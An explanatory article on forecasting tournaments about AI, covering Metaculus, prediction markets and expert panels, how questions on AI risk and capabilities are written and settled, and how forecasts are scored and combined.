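# Forecasting tournaments on AI questions and their use for AI safety and policy

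## What is a forecasting tournament on AI, and why would anyone making AI policy want one?

In a forecasting tournament, many people give probabilities for a fixed set of questions about the future. The organisers score the forecasts once the outcomes are known, and often award prizes. Tournaments on artificial intelligence ask, for example, how well AI systems will do on a standard test by the end of next year, how much AI companies will earn, or when machines will match people at most mental work. The method grew out of geopolitical forecasting research that the US government funded in the 2010s. People who work on AI safety and policy adopted it because they have to make decisions now about systems nobody has built yet, and because the experts they might ask disagree widely.

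In late 2024 the website AI Digest opened a tournament of this kind, which it called a survey, with questions that would settle at the end of 2025. One was whether OpenAI, the company behind ChatGPT, would report by then that a model had reached "high" risk for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear (CBRN) threats. OpenAI's scale ran from low through medium and high to critical, and its models were rated medium at the time. A model would be rated high if it could help an expert devise a new kind of threat, or give people with basic training in a field such as biology enough help to create a CBRN threat. The tournament drew 421 people, and the median answer was 30%, according to *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress*, an analysis by Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI trends. Metaculus, a website that hosts forecasting questions, carried the same question from 4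 December 2024. Metaculus' *Will an AI system be reported by OpenAI as of December 31st …* (2024) at one point showed 40%, from nine forecasters.

In July 2025 OpenAI released ChatGPT agent, which can operate a web browser and run code for its user, according to OpenAI's *ChatGPT Agent System Card* (2025). The company classed it as high "even without definitive evidence", according to *Risky Business*, a commentary from NTI, a nonprofit that works on nuclear and biological threats. Epoch AI says a later model, GPT-5.2, seems to have met the bar. The organisers settled the question as Yes.

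Many of the doubters had argued that a model would struggle to come up with a novel threat, and Epoch AI's analyst thinks they were right about that. They were wrong about the other half of the definition, which covers help to novices. The organisers had to void a related question, on whether OpenAI's rating for persuasion would rise, because OpenAI dropped the category in April 2025.

Strictly, the question was about what OpenAI would report. A cautious company could cause it to resolve Yes before anyone had shown that the danger was real, and a secretive one could cause it to resolve No even after someone had. Tournaments accept this kind of gap because everyone must be able to check the answer. *Suggest Questions For Metaculus/ACX Forecasting Contest*, a call for questions on the popular blog Astral Codex Ten, explains that a contest can't include a question on whether Congress will do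 a good job, but can include one on whether its approval rating will be above 40% on a given day. A question's resolution criteria are the written rules for how it settles, including which source and date to use.

### Judging a probability

If an event given a 30% chance happens, that alone doesn't show the forecast was bad. The test is calibration, the match between stated probabilities and how often events happen. About 30% of all the events a forecaster puts at 30% should happen. In AI Digest's tournament, three questions on OpenAI's risk ratings settled. Their median forecasts were 60%, 30% and 65%, and all three came out Yes. If those probabilities were right and the questions independent, that would happen about 12% of the time (0.6 × 0.3 × 0.65). The result is a little suspicious, but it doesn't prove the forecasts were miscalibrated, especially as one company's reports settled all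 three questions.

A good forecaster is well calibrated and also gives high probabilities to the events that happen and low probabilities to those that don't. If 40 of 100 events happen, someone who said 40% every time is perfectly calibrated but hasn't indicated which 40 to expect. The scoring rules that tournaments use reward both qualities.

Some questions ask for a date or an amount. Forecasters then spread their probability over a range, and the platform publishes the median. In *When will an AI win a Gold Medal in the International Olympiad*, qumeric (2022) asked Metaculus users about a programming contest for school students. The community's forecast was 28 November 2025, but the question resolved to 3 February 2025, almost ten months earlier.

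The belief that some people are reliably good at forecasting comes mostly from the work of the psychologist Philip Tetlock. His Good Judgment Project recruited volunteers for a tournament on geopolitical questions run by IARPA, the research funder of the US intelligence agencies. According to Ezra Karger in the interview *Ezra Karger on what superforecasters and experts think about existential risks*, ordinary people forecast as well as experts in some domains, and perhaps better. Karger may be inclined to favor this work, since he is research director of the Forecasting Research Institute, which Tetlock helped to found. The best volunteers were called superforecasters. *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (2025) gives the usual definition of a superforecaster as someone in the top 2% for accuracy in a year of the IARPA tournament, or a very accurate forecaster on Good Judgment Open, a public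 site from which superforecasters are also recruited. It also cites a 2015 study by Mellers and colleagues in which superforecasters stayed accurate over several years, which they would not have done by luck. But a good record on geopolitical questions is only indirect evidence of skill at forecasting AI.

Tetlock's group also found that combining forecasts improves accuracy. Some people guess too high and others too low, so their errors partly cancel in an average or a median, and the combined forecast tends to beat most of the individual ones. The errors don't cancel when everyone is wrong in the same direction.

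### Platforms, markets and panels

METR, a nonprofit that tests AI systems, estimates each model's "time horizon", which is the length of the tasks it can complete with a given reliability, measured by how long a human expert would need. In 2026, three quite different kinds of forecasters were answering nearly the same question about how long the time horizon at 80% reliability would be by the end of the year.

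Metaculus is an open platform where anyone may forecast and nobody bets. Its Community Prediction is the median of the forecasts, with more weight given to recent ones. The time-horizon question, which asked whether METR's figure would reach three hours, belonged to a yearly contest that Metaculus runs with Astral Codex Ten. In the *ACX/Metaculus Prediction Contest 2026*, the forecasts standing on 17 January decide who shares $10,000, and later updates count only towards the site's leaderboards. An open platform therefore offers mostly reputation and a little prize money, and it attracts people who enjoy forecasting and choose the questions that interest them. *Will OpenAI announce a GPT-5 AI model in 2025* (2025) drew 393 forecasters. *When will OpenAI first report that an AI system has achieved the …* (2025), which asks when OpenAI's models will reach the high and critical levels of biological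 and chemical risk, had drawn one. That forecaster predicted that a model would reach the high level in April 2026. OpenAI released ChatGPT agent, which had a high rating, sixteen days after the question opened.

In a prediction market, traders buy and sell a contract that pays, say, $1 if an event happens. If the contract costs 30 cents and a trader thinks the true chance is 50%, each one offers an expected profit of 20 cents, and the trader's buying pushes the price up. The price therefore serves as a forecast. This attracts people who think they know better than the crowd and will bet on it, with real money or, on Manifold, play money. Manifold's *[ACX 2026] Will an AI model reach a 3 hour time horizon* stood at 86% at one point. Having money at stake also makes people care about the exact wording of the rules. Astral Codex Ten's *Mantic Monday* quotes the rules of a market on whether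 Ali Khamenei, Iran's Supreme Leader, would be out of power. Being "prevented from fulfilling his duties" was enough to count, and the post raises the question of whether getting stuck in a lift and missing a key meeting would qualify.

The Forecasting Research Institute runs the third kind, an expert panel. It has put the same questions to AI experts, superforecasters and members of the public in repeated waves since June 2025. Panels usually pay people for their time, which brings in specialists who wouldn't compete for a place on a leaderboard. The institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* reports median forecasts for the longest 80% time horizon METR would measure by the end of 2026: 3.4 hours from experts, 3.5 from superforecasters and 3 from the public, compared with 1.5 hours when the survey began. The panel's figures take longer and cost more to collect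 than the market's 86%, but they show what each group believes and how its views change, which the market's single figure does not.

### What a forecast could be good for

The most obvious use of a forecast is to inform a decision directly. Karger helps to produce a short-run index of retail sales, which staff at the Federal Reserve Bank of Chicago use when they discuss the state of the economy. An AI equivalent would be a forecast for a health agency deciding in December 2024 whether to pay for stricter checks on orders of synthetic DNA before the next models arrived. A forecast of a 30% or a 70% chance of a high rating within the year might well have changed that decision. The forecast has to arrive before the decision is made and address the question the decision depends on. Even then it may not help much. Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues (2026) point out that an official who knows an event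 has a 20% chance of happening still knows little about whether a given action would change that chance. Their RAND report, *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis*, which language models largely drafted and RAND researchers checked and revised, calls for more conditional forecasts, which give the probability of an event if the government takes an action and the probability if it doesn't.

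A less demanding use of forecasting is early warning, where forecasters help pick the signs that should make a government revisit its plans. For METR's *Forecasting the Impacts of AI R&D Acceleration* (2025), experts and superforecasters considered which test results would change their expectations about AI systems speeding up AI research. They would change their expectations if AI systems beat human researchers at open-ended, month-long projects, but not if they beat humans at the day-long tasks of RE-Bench, a set of machine-learning problems, because many of them already expected AI to exhaust that test by 2027. By the end of 2025 a model had passed the human baseline, at least on the five of seven tasks that Epoch AI had results for, so an agency that had chosen RE-Bench as its trigger would have been alerted within months and learned little. A warning system also needs short-range questions,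 frequent updates, and an agreement in advance on how to respond to a bad result.

Forecasts can also give people shared knowledge of how fast AI is moving relative to expectations. The claim that progress has been fast means little until someone has written down what they expected. Participants in AI Digest's tournament were bullish on AI, and half thought that machines would outdo human workers at every task by 2030. Even so, their median forecast for the combined annualised revenue of OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI was $16 billion, and the actual figure was $30.4 billion. A stale starting figure in the question explains part of the miss, but Epoch AI estimates that forecasters with the right one would still have predicted about $19 billion at best. Participants overestimated public concern, expecting 2% of Americans to name technology as the country's most important problem when about 0.6%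 did. One person's forecasts can also show how progress compares with expectations. Planned Obsolescence's *I underestimated AI capabilities again* (2026) reviews software engineering forecasts that its author had made only a month before, and already finds them much too conservative. Such comparisons can be useful even if they don't inform a decision, but they require asking similar questions year after year of a group whose leanings readers know.

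AI policy is full of confident people, and a tournament helps show whose judgement to trust by making them commit to forecasts. Astral Codex Ten's *Open Thread 419* reports that Peter Wildeford, who helps lead the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy, came first of 2,975 in the blog's contest the previous year. The blog's host already relied on Wildeford's writing on geopolitics. One good year can be luck, so it matters more that Wildeford regularly makes the top 20 or so. Wildeford came 14th in AI Digest's tournament, but that ranking rests on ten settled questions, which is a weak basis for ranking anyone. AI Digest's *AI 2025 Forecasts* (2025) also notes that OpenAI announced a strong new model, o3, while entries were still open, and that later forecasts were generally more bullish, so some entrants knew things that others didn't. Ranking people takes a lot of questions, on almost any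 subject, answered by the same people at about the same time.

Finally, tournaments can expose disagreement. Karger complains that in policy debates about catastrophic risk, almost nobody states the probability they start from, so others have nothing definite to dispute. The Forecasting Research Institute once brought together 22 people who were either very worried or very sceptical about AI. The worried group put the risk of an AI catastrophe by 2100 at 25%, and the sceptics put it at 0.1%. Yet both groups gave about a 90% chance that AI would surpass people in nearly all economically relevant work by then. When the institute asked about a broader set of bad outcomes over the next 1,000 years, the worried group said 40% and the sceptics 30%. Much of their disagreement was therefore about timing, and an official who assumed the sceptics thought AI harmless would have been wrong. The exercise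 depended on bringing both groups together and giving them time to explain their views, and it worked even though the 1,000-year forecasts can't be checked in anyone's lifetime.

These uses require different tournament designs. Ranking forecasters takes dozens of questions that settle within a year, and the quickest way to get them is to ask about test scores and product launches, which few policy decisions depend on. A ministry may want an answer within days to a single hard conditional question, such as what a proposed law would do if it passed. Such a question can be useless for scoring, because if the law never passes, nobody finds out what it would have done. It therefore makes little sense to ask whether AI forecasting works without specifying the use.

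Critics say that the questions tournaments can settle are seldom the ones that matter, and that forecasts on the biggest questions, the arrival of human-level AI and the chance of catastrophe, can't be scored in time to be useful. They also say that a probability alone gives officials no reasons to act on. Some critics, including successful forecasters, say that funders have spent a great deal on tournaments and can point to very few decisions that the tournaments changed.

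## How are AI question sets chosen and written?

Metaculus tournaments often start with a nonprofit, government agency or other organisation that wants forecasts on a subject. The most accurate forecasters share a prize pool. A "question series" works the same way but has no prize money. Metaculus staff write many of the questions, but any registered user can propose one.

Volunteer moderators elected by Metaculus users review the proposals, typically within a week or two according to Metaculus' *Question writing and submission guidelines*. They mostly check wording. Metaculus' *Question Approval Checklist* tells them to make sure that the headline exactly matches the resolution criteria, that there is a fallback if the question isn't really about the named source, and that the resolution doesn't depend on someone using particular words. A question about when a losing candidate will concede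 fails the last test, because a politician under pressure will say something vague. Formal terms are an exception, so moderators can accept a question on whether OpenAI will give a model a "high" rating, which has a written definition.

Each question has an opening date, a closing date after which nobody can change a forecast, and a resolution date, which is often a guess at when the answer will be known. In the Metaculus Cup, a general contest, staff list new questions as "Upcoming" three days before they open so that forecasters can prepare and give feedback, according to *The Metaculus Cup Series Is Live*. Once a question opens, Metaculus strongly discourages edits because people have already forecast on the old wording. It also hides the Community Prediction at first so that the first few forecasts don't anchor later ones.

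Only Metaculus's administrators can settle a question. For questions that Metaculus thinks might be among its most important 1%, it can appoint a Resolution Council, a named person or group with authority to decide. Administrators mark a question Ambiguous if they can't establish what happened, and Annulled if the facts are clear but the question no longer works, usually because one of its assumptions stopped being true. AI Digest's voided question on OpenAI's persuasion rating would count as Annulled. Metaculus doesn't score forecasts on Ambiguous or Annulled questions. *Automating Forecasting Question Generation and Resolution for AI Evaluation* (Bosse, Mühlbacher and colleagues, 2026) puts Metaculus's historical annulment rate at about 8%.

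Metaculus compares resolution criteria to a legal contract, and its administrators follow the text where they can, even if the author clearly meant something else. This is fair to forecasters who read the rules carefully. But a question can then have an answer that most people consider fairly clear and still resolve the other way on a technicality, as one commenter on *Ambiguity in prediction market resolution is harmful* complains. An official who reads only the headline and the percentage won't know about the technicality.

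### The AI question sets of 2026

Metaculus's main AI tournament of 2026, the *Labor Automation Tournament*, is about jobs. Its partners are two philanthropic organisations, Renaissance Philanthropy and the Schultz Family Foundation. Its 93 questions include how many software developers the United States will employ in 2030 and 2035, and what share of workers will use AI every day. The prizes total $35,000. Metaculus will pay $5,000 for good comments by November 2026, $10,000 in 2031 for accuracy on the nearer questions, and $20,000 in 2036 for accuracy on the later ones.

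According to Metaculus' *Labor Automation Forecasting Hub*, which publishes the combined forecasts, staff chose the occupations from official US statistics covering 830. They picked large occupations, ones that the press had described as threatened, and a mixture that earlier research had rated as more or less exposed to AI. More than 30 outsiders gave advice, including people from METR, the OECD and the European Commission. Relying on government statistics makes these questions easy to settle but limits them to what the government counts. One forecaster quoted on the hub points out that the statistics may come to count as work some activities that look more like leisure than today's jobs do. A set this large is also limited by how many people forecast on each question. Metaculus reports a site median of 27 active forecasters per question and considers a question with 60 or more well populated.

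Readers of the blog Astral Codex Ten suggested all of the 2026 questions for the contest it runs with Metaculus. The questions cover US politics, AI, international affairs and culture, and the ten readers with the best suggestions won between $150 and $700. According to Astral Codex Ten, the previous contest had only 33 questions and drew more than 4,500 forecasters. A short list on mixed subjects attracts many forecasters, but it has room for only a few AI questions, and those are the ones that interest the blog's readers.

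The tournament with the largest prizes is for AI bots, and its questions needn't concern AI. *Announcing Metaculus Summer 2026 FutureEval Bot Tournament* announces $50,000 in prizes for a season of 300 to 500 questions, and there are three seasons a year. Anthropic, Google and OpenAI donate credits so that entrants can run the companies' models for free. Metaculus' *Spring 2026 AI Forecasting Benchmark Series* put that season's prize pool at $58,000, including prizes for a series of smaller two-week contests.

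Two older sets are closer to what people in AI safety argue about. In June 2025, Metaculus (2025) opened a series on the main claims of *AI 2027*, a scenario by Daniel Kokotajlo, Scott Alexander and others in which AI systems rapidly improve themselves while the United States and China race. The other set has 27 questions on Chinese AI chips and stays open until January 2033. Metaculus' *Tournaments* lists no prize for it.

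### Questions that can be settled and questions that matter

Metaculus asks question writers to apply a test that it credits to Philip Tetlock. A question passes if a clairvoyant could look into the future and say definitely whether the event happened. One of Metaculus's examples of a question that fails is "Will an AI exhibit a goal not supplied by its human creators?" This is close to the central worry of AI safety, but the clairvoyant couldn't answer it because nobody has said what would count as a goal or how to tell where it came from.

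Metaculus suggests replacing a vague question with several precise ones. To cover the decline of the United States as a world power, for example, it suggests asking whether the country will lose first place in the IMF's GDP rankings, whether the dollar will stop being the top reserve currency, and whether public debt will pass 200% of GDP. All of these can be checked, but none is the same as decline, since a country could plausibly do badly on one and remain as powerful as ever. The time needed to settle a question also favors narrow questions that are easy to check. Metaculus rejects questions that would take an administrator more than about 15 minutes to settle, unless it thinks them important enough, and finding out whether an AI system contributed to a disaster would take much longer.

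Question writers can instead state the principle behind a question and a procedure for deciding the details later, which *Systematizing Epistemics* describes as back-loading the work. A judge can then rule on what people actually cared about, but forecasters have to predict how the judge will rule as well as what will happen. Writing everything down in advance avoids this problem only for the cases the writer thought of. *Types of specification problems in forecasting* describes a seemingly precise 2016 bet on whether, by the end of 2021, a restaurant would regularly sell a dish made mainly of cultured meat for under $100. By late 2021, the two parties needed an arbiter to decide what "regularly", "sell" and "restaurant" meant.

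### The two AGI questions

*Best practices for question writing* uses "AGI" as an example of a term with too many meanings to forecast. Metaculus has two long-running questions on it anyway, and both deal with the problem by substituting a list of tests. Anthony (2020), in *When will the first weakly general AI system be devised*, opened the easier one in January 2020. At first it had a grander title, Metaculus' *When will the first Artificial General Intelligence system be devised*, and the original wording called for a single system that could do the following:

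- pass a Turing test, in which judges try to tell a machine from a person by conversation, of the kind that would win the silver medal in the Loebner Prize, a chatbot competition;
- score at least 90% on a hard version of the Winograd Schema Challenge, which tests whether a system can work out what a pronoun refers to;
- reach the 75th percentile of human students on the mathematics section of the SAT, the US college entrance exam, from images of the pages and with fewer than ten SAT exams in its training data;
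- learn the Atari game *Montezuma's Revenge* and explore all 24 rooms after less than 100 hours of play.

The harder question asks for the "first general AI system". Longterm Wiki's *When Will the First General AI System Be Devised* preserves a copy from February 2026, and Manifold's *When will the first general AI system be devised* has what seems to be an older version. Again one system has to meet every criterion:

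- pass a two-hour Turing test with text, images and audio, in which the judges are trying hard to unmask the machine;
- assemble a 1:8 scale model of a Ferrari, or something equivalent, from written instructions when connected to suitable robotic hardware;
- average at least 90% on a large set of exam questions in many fields, compiled by Dan Hendrycks and colleagues;
- solve at least 90% of the interview-level programming problems in a benchmark called APPS at the first attempt.

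IEEE Spectrum's *Will We Know Artificial General Intelligence When We See It?* gives an ordinary definition of artificial general intelligence as AI that can match people's abilities at most tasks. By comparison, nothing on the "weakly general" list resembles a job. A system could meet all four criteria and still be unable to keep a company's accounts or handle a physical object.

The harder question adds the physical object but barely tests long pieces of work. *Clarifying and predicting AGI* proposes grading systems by how long their tasks would take a person. A "one-hour AGI" beats people at tasks such as writing short articles, and a "one-day AGI" at tasks such as developing new apps or negotiating business deals. Programming puzzles and exam questions fall near the bottom of that scale. The harder question doesn't test learning either. Manifold's *Is Metaculus' strong AGI question too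 weak?* raises the possibility that a rigid model, unable to develop new abilities for itself, would count. Traders there put the chance that the question is too weak at 76%, though only a handful took part. The exam criterion has also become easier. The older copy required at least 75% in every field as well as the 90% average, while the newer copy lets a system make up for a very low score in law with a very high one in physics.

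Both questions are too strict in other respects. A system that could do all office work but couldn't build the model Ferrari would not count as general, though it would matter a great deal to a labour ministry. A judge can identify most chatbots by asking for something their developers have trained them to refuse, which doesn't test intelligence. And a developer that trains on a large part of the web would struggle to show that its training data included fewer than ten SAT exams.

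Defenders of the lists say the tests should be judged together. They argue that passing any one proves little, but a single system that passed four such different tests without special training for each could surely do much else. That was a reasonable assumption in 2020. But it depends on the system having no special training, and apart from the limit on SAT exams, the criteria only rule out combining separate systems. The use of two lists also partly explains why the forecast dates for "AGI" on Metaculus differ by years, and anyone quoting a date should say which list it refers to.

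### When the benchmark moves

Question writers like benchmarks because someone else publishes the scores and an administrator can look them up in a minute. However, AI benchmarks quickly stop being useful.

In 2025 the Forecasting Research Institute asked its panel whether AI would saturate FrontierMath, Epoch AI's collection of very hard mathematics problems, by the end of 2030. A benchmark is saturated when AI scores reach its practical ceiling. In June 2026 Epoch AI issued a corrected version that addressed errors in 42% of the problems. By September OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra had scored 97.6% on the hardest tier of the corrected version, and Epoch AI declared that tier saturated.

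A question written in 2025 about the best score on that tier at the end of 2026 would probably not have specified which version counted. The old version could mark a model wrong for correctly solving a faulty problem, so a forecaster might have judged AI's abilities correctly but still mispredicted the score. With the new version, a question opened in October 2026 would have almost nothing left to forecast. Metaculus's default policy is to replace a defunct or inadequate source with a functional equivalent. That works for unemployment figures, but not when a harder benchmark replaces an easier one, because the two aren't equivalent.

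A high score can also mean less than it seems to. The institute described saturation of FrontierMath as AI being able to solve, on its own, a typical problem that might take a PhD student several days. That may be accurate, but a PhD student also has to find problems worth solving and convince other people that the solutions are correct. A test with prepared problems and known answers doesn't measure those skills.

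### A vote share that became a probability

A carefully worded question can still mislead if people misreport the answers. This happened to the Forecasting Research Institute in November 2025 with one of its panel's most quotable questions.

Panelists read three scenarios for the end of 2030. In the "rapid" scenario, AI writes novels worthy of a Pulitzer Prize and compresses years of research into days or weeks. In the "slow" scenario, it is a useful assistant. No official statistic will show which scenario came true, so the institute tied the question to a panel vote at the end of 2030. Panelists predicted what percentage of the panel would then choose each scenario as the best match for reality. The first report presented the experts' average forecasts as a 23% chance of rapid progress and a 28% chance of slow progress.

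Critics pointed out that nobody had given those probabilities. A forecaster who expects a candidate to win 55% of the vote could put the candidate's chance of winning at 90%. Similarly, a panelist who is certain that opinion in 2030 will be split, with 23% choosing "rapid", answers 23%. A panelist who thinks there is a 23% chance of a transformation so obvious that everyone will choose "rapid", and that otherwise no one will, might also answer 23% by averaging over the possible outcomes. Readers can't tell from the answers which of these very different beliefs a panelist held.

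One of the report's authors first defended the use of probabilities, arguing that a panel's later judgement can stand in for the truth, and offered to add that each scenario was only the "best match". By 2 December the institute had gone further and revised the report and the public announcement to say that the average expert thinks 23% of panelists will say that the world most closely resembles the rapid scenario. The new wording is accurate but much harder to use, because an agency that wants the probability of rapid progress still can't get it from this question.

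The scenarios themselves had a weakness, which rewording the results could not fix. Even in the slow scenario, AI does about half of the freelance software jobs that take a person eight hours, and household robots make coffee. One critic thought this was close to AGI, while other people, according to the author, thought it had already happened.

### Turning one worry into four questions

Suppose a ministry is worried in October 2026 that AI could soon automate AI research. This worry fails the clairvoyant's test as a question because it doesn't specify how much of the research would be automated or how anyone would know. The four questions below could replace it, and each would resolve by 1 October 2028.

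1. *Will METR report a model with a 50% time horizon of at least 160 hours?* A Yes would show that AI can complete, half the time, well-defined tasks that take an expert about a month of working hours. It wouldn't show that AI can decide which research is worth doing. A No might mean only that METR had no tasks long enough to measure it.
2. *Will OpenAI, Anthropic or Google DeepMind announce that a model has crossed the company's own threshold for automating AI research?* The question would have to quote each threshold as it stands today, because companies rewrite them. A Yes would show that a company with inside knowledge was prepared to say so publicly, perhaps at some cost to itself. As with the question on OpenAI's CBRN rating, though, either answer would depend partly on how cautious or secretive the company was.
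3. *Will a randomised trial with at least 50 professional AI researchers find that AI tools let them finish research tasks at least twice as fast?* This is the best of the four as evidence that AI speeds up the work. It wouldn't show that whole laboratories move twice as fast, since experiments also wait for computing power. If nobody runs such a trial, a No would be meaningless, so the rules should annul the question in that case.
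4. *Will OpenAI and Anthropic together advertise fewer than half as many research jobs on 1 October 2028 as on 1 October 2026?* An administrator could count these from saved copies of the careers pages. A Yes would show that the companies were looking for far fewer researchers, but a funding crisis could cause that as easily as automation could. A No wouldn't be reassuring, because a company might hire more people to direct its AI systems.

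The question about the trial would be the most informative for the ministry, but it is the least likely to produce an answer. The job count question is almost certain to produce one, though the ministry would learn the least from it. I expect a volunteer moderator would approve the job count question with little scrutiny and query the one about the trial.

### Letting machines write the questions

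Writing questions this way is slow, and several groups have tried to automate it. Bosse and Mühlbacher's team at FutureSearch, a forecasting company, tested its own system. Language models with web access read 2,500 news articles and company revenue forecasts and proposed 14,073 questions. Other models removed any that were trivial, ambiguous or hard to settle automatically, and a last step removed duplicates. That left 1,499 questions, all due to settle between mid-October and the end of December 2025.

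Outside forecasters rated 149 of the remaining questions. They accepted about 75%, called 17% trivial or uninteresting, and rejected 8% as flawed. An expert also resolved 100 questions by hand, taking 13 minutes each on average, and judged that 3 needed annulling. From this Bosse and colleagues estimate an annulment rate of about 4% and say that their system does better than Metaculus, whose rate is 8%. The evidence for that is thin, because their 95% interval runs from 1.1% to 8.4%, which includes Metaculus's rate, and their questions had only about three months to go wrong, while many of Metaculus's run for years.

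Settling questions automatically worked fairly well, with errors on 4 of the 100. Two of those questions should have been annulled but weren't. The models tended to rely on search results without checking whether the rules allowed that source.

Metaculus already uses software to write and settle about 60 questions a round for MiniBench, its two-week bot contest. It expects the results to be somewhat noisier than those of its main tournament. This hardly matters for testing bots, because a few bad questions among hundreds of good ones have little effect, but one bad question would matter much more to a ministry that asks only four. Automation also hasn't yet done much to produce questions about AI. FutureSearch sorted its 1,499 questions into twelve topics, which included hurricanes and the Gaza war but not AI. Its filters also kept only questions that another model could "very certainly"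 settle. If the ministry gave such a system its worry about AI research, the system would therefore be more likely to return the question about the job count than the one about the trial.

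## How are forecasts combined, scored and rewarded?

When a question settles, the organisers need a rule that turns each forecaster's probability and the outcome into a score. The obvious rule, which gives forecasters the probability they put on what happened, rewards exaggeration. Under this rule, a forecast of 80% scores 0.8 if the event occurs and 0.2 if it doesn't. Metaculus' *Scores FAQ* illustrates the problem with a die, which has about a 17% chance of landing on six. Someone who forecasts 17% for a six scores 0.72 per roll on average, but someone who forecasts 5% scores 0.80.

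Statisticians call a scoring rule proper if forecasters get their best average score by saying exactly what they believe. The Brier score and the log score are both proper. Write p for the probability a forecaster gives to an event, and x for the outcome, which is 1 if the event happens and 0 if it doesn't. Then:

Brier score = (p − x)²

Log score = ln p if the event happens, and ln(1 − p) if it doesn't

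The Brier score is a penalty, so lower is better. The log score is zero for a perfect forecast and negative for any other, so higher is better. Here is how a 70% and a 90% forecast score under each.

| Forecast | Brier, event happens | Brier, it doesn't | Log, event happens | Log, it doesn't |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 70% | 0.09 | 0.49 | −0.36 | −1.20 |
| 90% | 0.01 | 0.81 | −0.11 | −2.30 |

Under the Brier score, where lower is better, the bolder forecast lowers the score by 0.08 if the event happens and raises it by 0.32 if it doesn't. The possible increase is four times the possible reduction, so the bolder forecast has the better expected score only if the event's true chance is above 80%.

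If the true chance of an event is q and a forecaster states p, the expected Brier penalty is q(1 − p)² + (1 − q)p², which equals q(1 − q) + (p − q)². The forecaster can't affect the first term, and the second is zero only when p = q, so the expected penalty is lowest when the forecast matches the true chance. A forecaster who believes 80% and says 80% expects a penalty of 0.16, and saying 95% instead adds 0.15², or 0.0225. The same holds for the log score, whose expected value, q ln p + (1 − q) ln(1 − p), is highest at p = q.

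The Brier and log scores differ most on extreme forecasts. If an event doesn't happen, the Brier penalty is 0.94 for a forecast of 97% and almost exactly 1 for a forecast of 99.999%. A commenter on *How does forecast quantity impact forecast quality on Metaculus?* objects that this hardly distinguishes the two forecasts, though the second was far more reckless. Under the log score, moving from 99% to 99.9% gains 0.009 if the event happens and loses 2.3 if it doesn't. Metaculus prefers the log score because it wants to forecast unlikely events with large consequences, where the difference between 1% and 0.1% matters. A forecast of 0% for something that then happened would score minus infinity, so the site accepts only probabilities from 0.1% to 99.9%.

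### Scoring people against each other

Even a forecaster who knows an event's true probability, q, has an expected Brier penalty of q(1 − q), which is largest when q is 50%. Raw scores are therefore hard to compare, because someone who answers easy questions will look better than someone who answers hard ones. *Alignment Problems With Current Forecasting Platforms* (Sempere and Lawsen, 2021) shows that a forecaster who wants to protect an average Brier score of 0.09 should skip every question whose true probability is between 10% and 90%, even if they know that probability exactly. That would rule out most of the AI questions worth asking.

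Metaculus's Peer score accounts for question difficulty by comparing people on the same question. It is the forecaster's log score minus the average log score of everyone else, multiplied by 100. Suppose one forecaster says 80%, two others say 50% and 40%, and the event happens. The first scores 100 × (ln 0.8 − the average of ln 0.5 and ln 0.4), which is about 58. The second scores −12 and the third −46. The three scores add up to zero, as Peer scores on a question always do. If the event had not happened, the scores would have been −101, +37 and +64.

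A positive Peer score means only that the forecaster beat the others. If one person gives an event a 10% chance, everyone else gives it 5%, and it happens, that person scores +69, even though an official who relied on the 10% forecast would have been badly surprised. Metaculus also calculates a Baseline score, which compares each forecast with a flat 50%. A 90% forecast scores +85 if the event happens and −232 if it doesn't.

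### Dates and amounts

On a question about a date or an amount, Metaculus forecasters draw a curve showing how likely they think each value is. They set its peak and width with sliders and can combine up to five curves with different weights, according to Metaculus' *FAQ*. A forecaster can thus predict that a model will probably come out this spring but will otherwise be delayed by a year. Many questions also let forecasters assign some probability to values outside the range.

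The score is the logarithm of the height of the forecaster's probability curve at the true answer. On a question covering ten years, a forecaster with no idea spreads the probability evenly, which gives a height of 0.1 per year. A second forecaster puts 60% on 2028 and spreads the other 40% evenly over the remaining nine years. If the event happens in 2028, the second forecaster's curve is six times as high as the first's, and their log score is better by ln 6, about 1.8. If it happens in any other year, the second forecaster's curve has a height of only 0.044, and their log score is worse by about 0.8. Metaculus adds a thin even layer to every curve to prevent extreme scores. If the answer falls outside the range, Metaculus scores the probability the forecaster gave to that outcome, as it would a yes-or-no forecast.

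Metaculus scores a date forecast on how much probability it placed around the actual date, not on the published median. On the question about AI and the programming Olympiad, the community's median was almost ten months late, but its score depended on how much probability it had placed around 3 February 2025. Two forecasts with the same median can therefore score very differently. A ministry planning for an early arrival would want to see how much probability a forecast gives to early dates.

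### Making one forecast out of many

To calculate the Community Prediction, Metaculus keeps only each forecaster's latest forecast and orders them from oldest to newest. The nth forecast gets a weight proportional to e^√n, where e is about 2.718. The Community Prediction on a yes-or-no question is the weighted median, the probability with half the total weight on either side. With 100 forecasters, the newest dozen or so hold about half the weight, so a small group reacting to news can change the prediction a lot. Metaculus excludes bots' forecasts by default.

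The weights depend on the order of the forecasts, not their age, so the newest forecast on a neglected question can be old and still count the most. Metaculus therefore withdraws a forecast automatically after 10% of the question's lifetime, unless the forecaster reaffirms it or changes the setting. That is about five weeks on a one-year question. On a ten-year question it is a year, which is a long time in AI. Metaculus' *News* lists "important updates" to the automatic withdrawal feature in June 2025.

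Combining forecasts helps partly because the Brier score of an average forecast can never be worse than the average of the individual Brier scores, and it is better whenever the forecasters disagree. The three forecasters above average about 57%. If the event happens, that average forecast scores 0.188, while the individual scores average 0.217. If it doesn't, the figures are 0.321 and 0.350. The difference is 0.029 in both cases, which is the variance of the three forecasts. The best individual can still beat the average forecast, as the 80% forecaster does if the event happens, but nobody knows beforehand who that will be. A median isn't guaranteed to match or beat the average individual score, but one person typing 99% by mistake hardly changes it.

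*Decomposing the Effects of Crowd-Wisdom Aggregators* (Satopää, Salikhov and colleagues, 2022) uses a model that separates bias, information and noise. Combining forecasts removes much of the noise, which is scatter unrelated to the outcome. Taking the median doesn't remove bias, a lean in one direction, if most of the crowd shares it. For example, forecasters in AI Digest's tournament underestimated AI revenue, and taking the median of their answers couldn't correct that.

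Information is harder to combine. Suppose three people start at 50%, each finds a different piece of evidence, and each arrives at 70%. Their median is 70%, but someone who had seen all three pieces would say about 93%, because the odds multiply to (7/3)³, or about 12.7 to 1. If all three had read the same article, 70% would be right. In the IARPA tournament, Tetlock's team assumed that its forecasters had different evidence and moved its combined forecasts towards 0% or 100%, for example from 70% to 85%. This adjustment, called extremizing, is risky for AI questions because many forecasters read the same few blogs and watch the same benchmarks.

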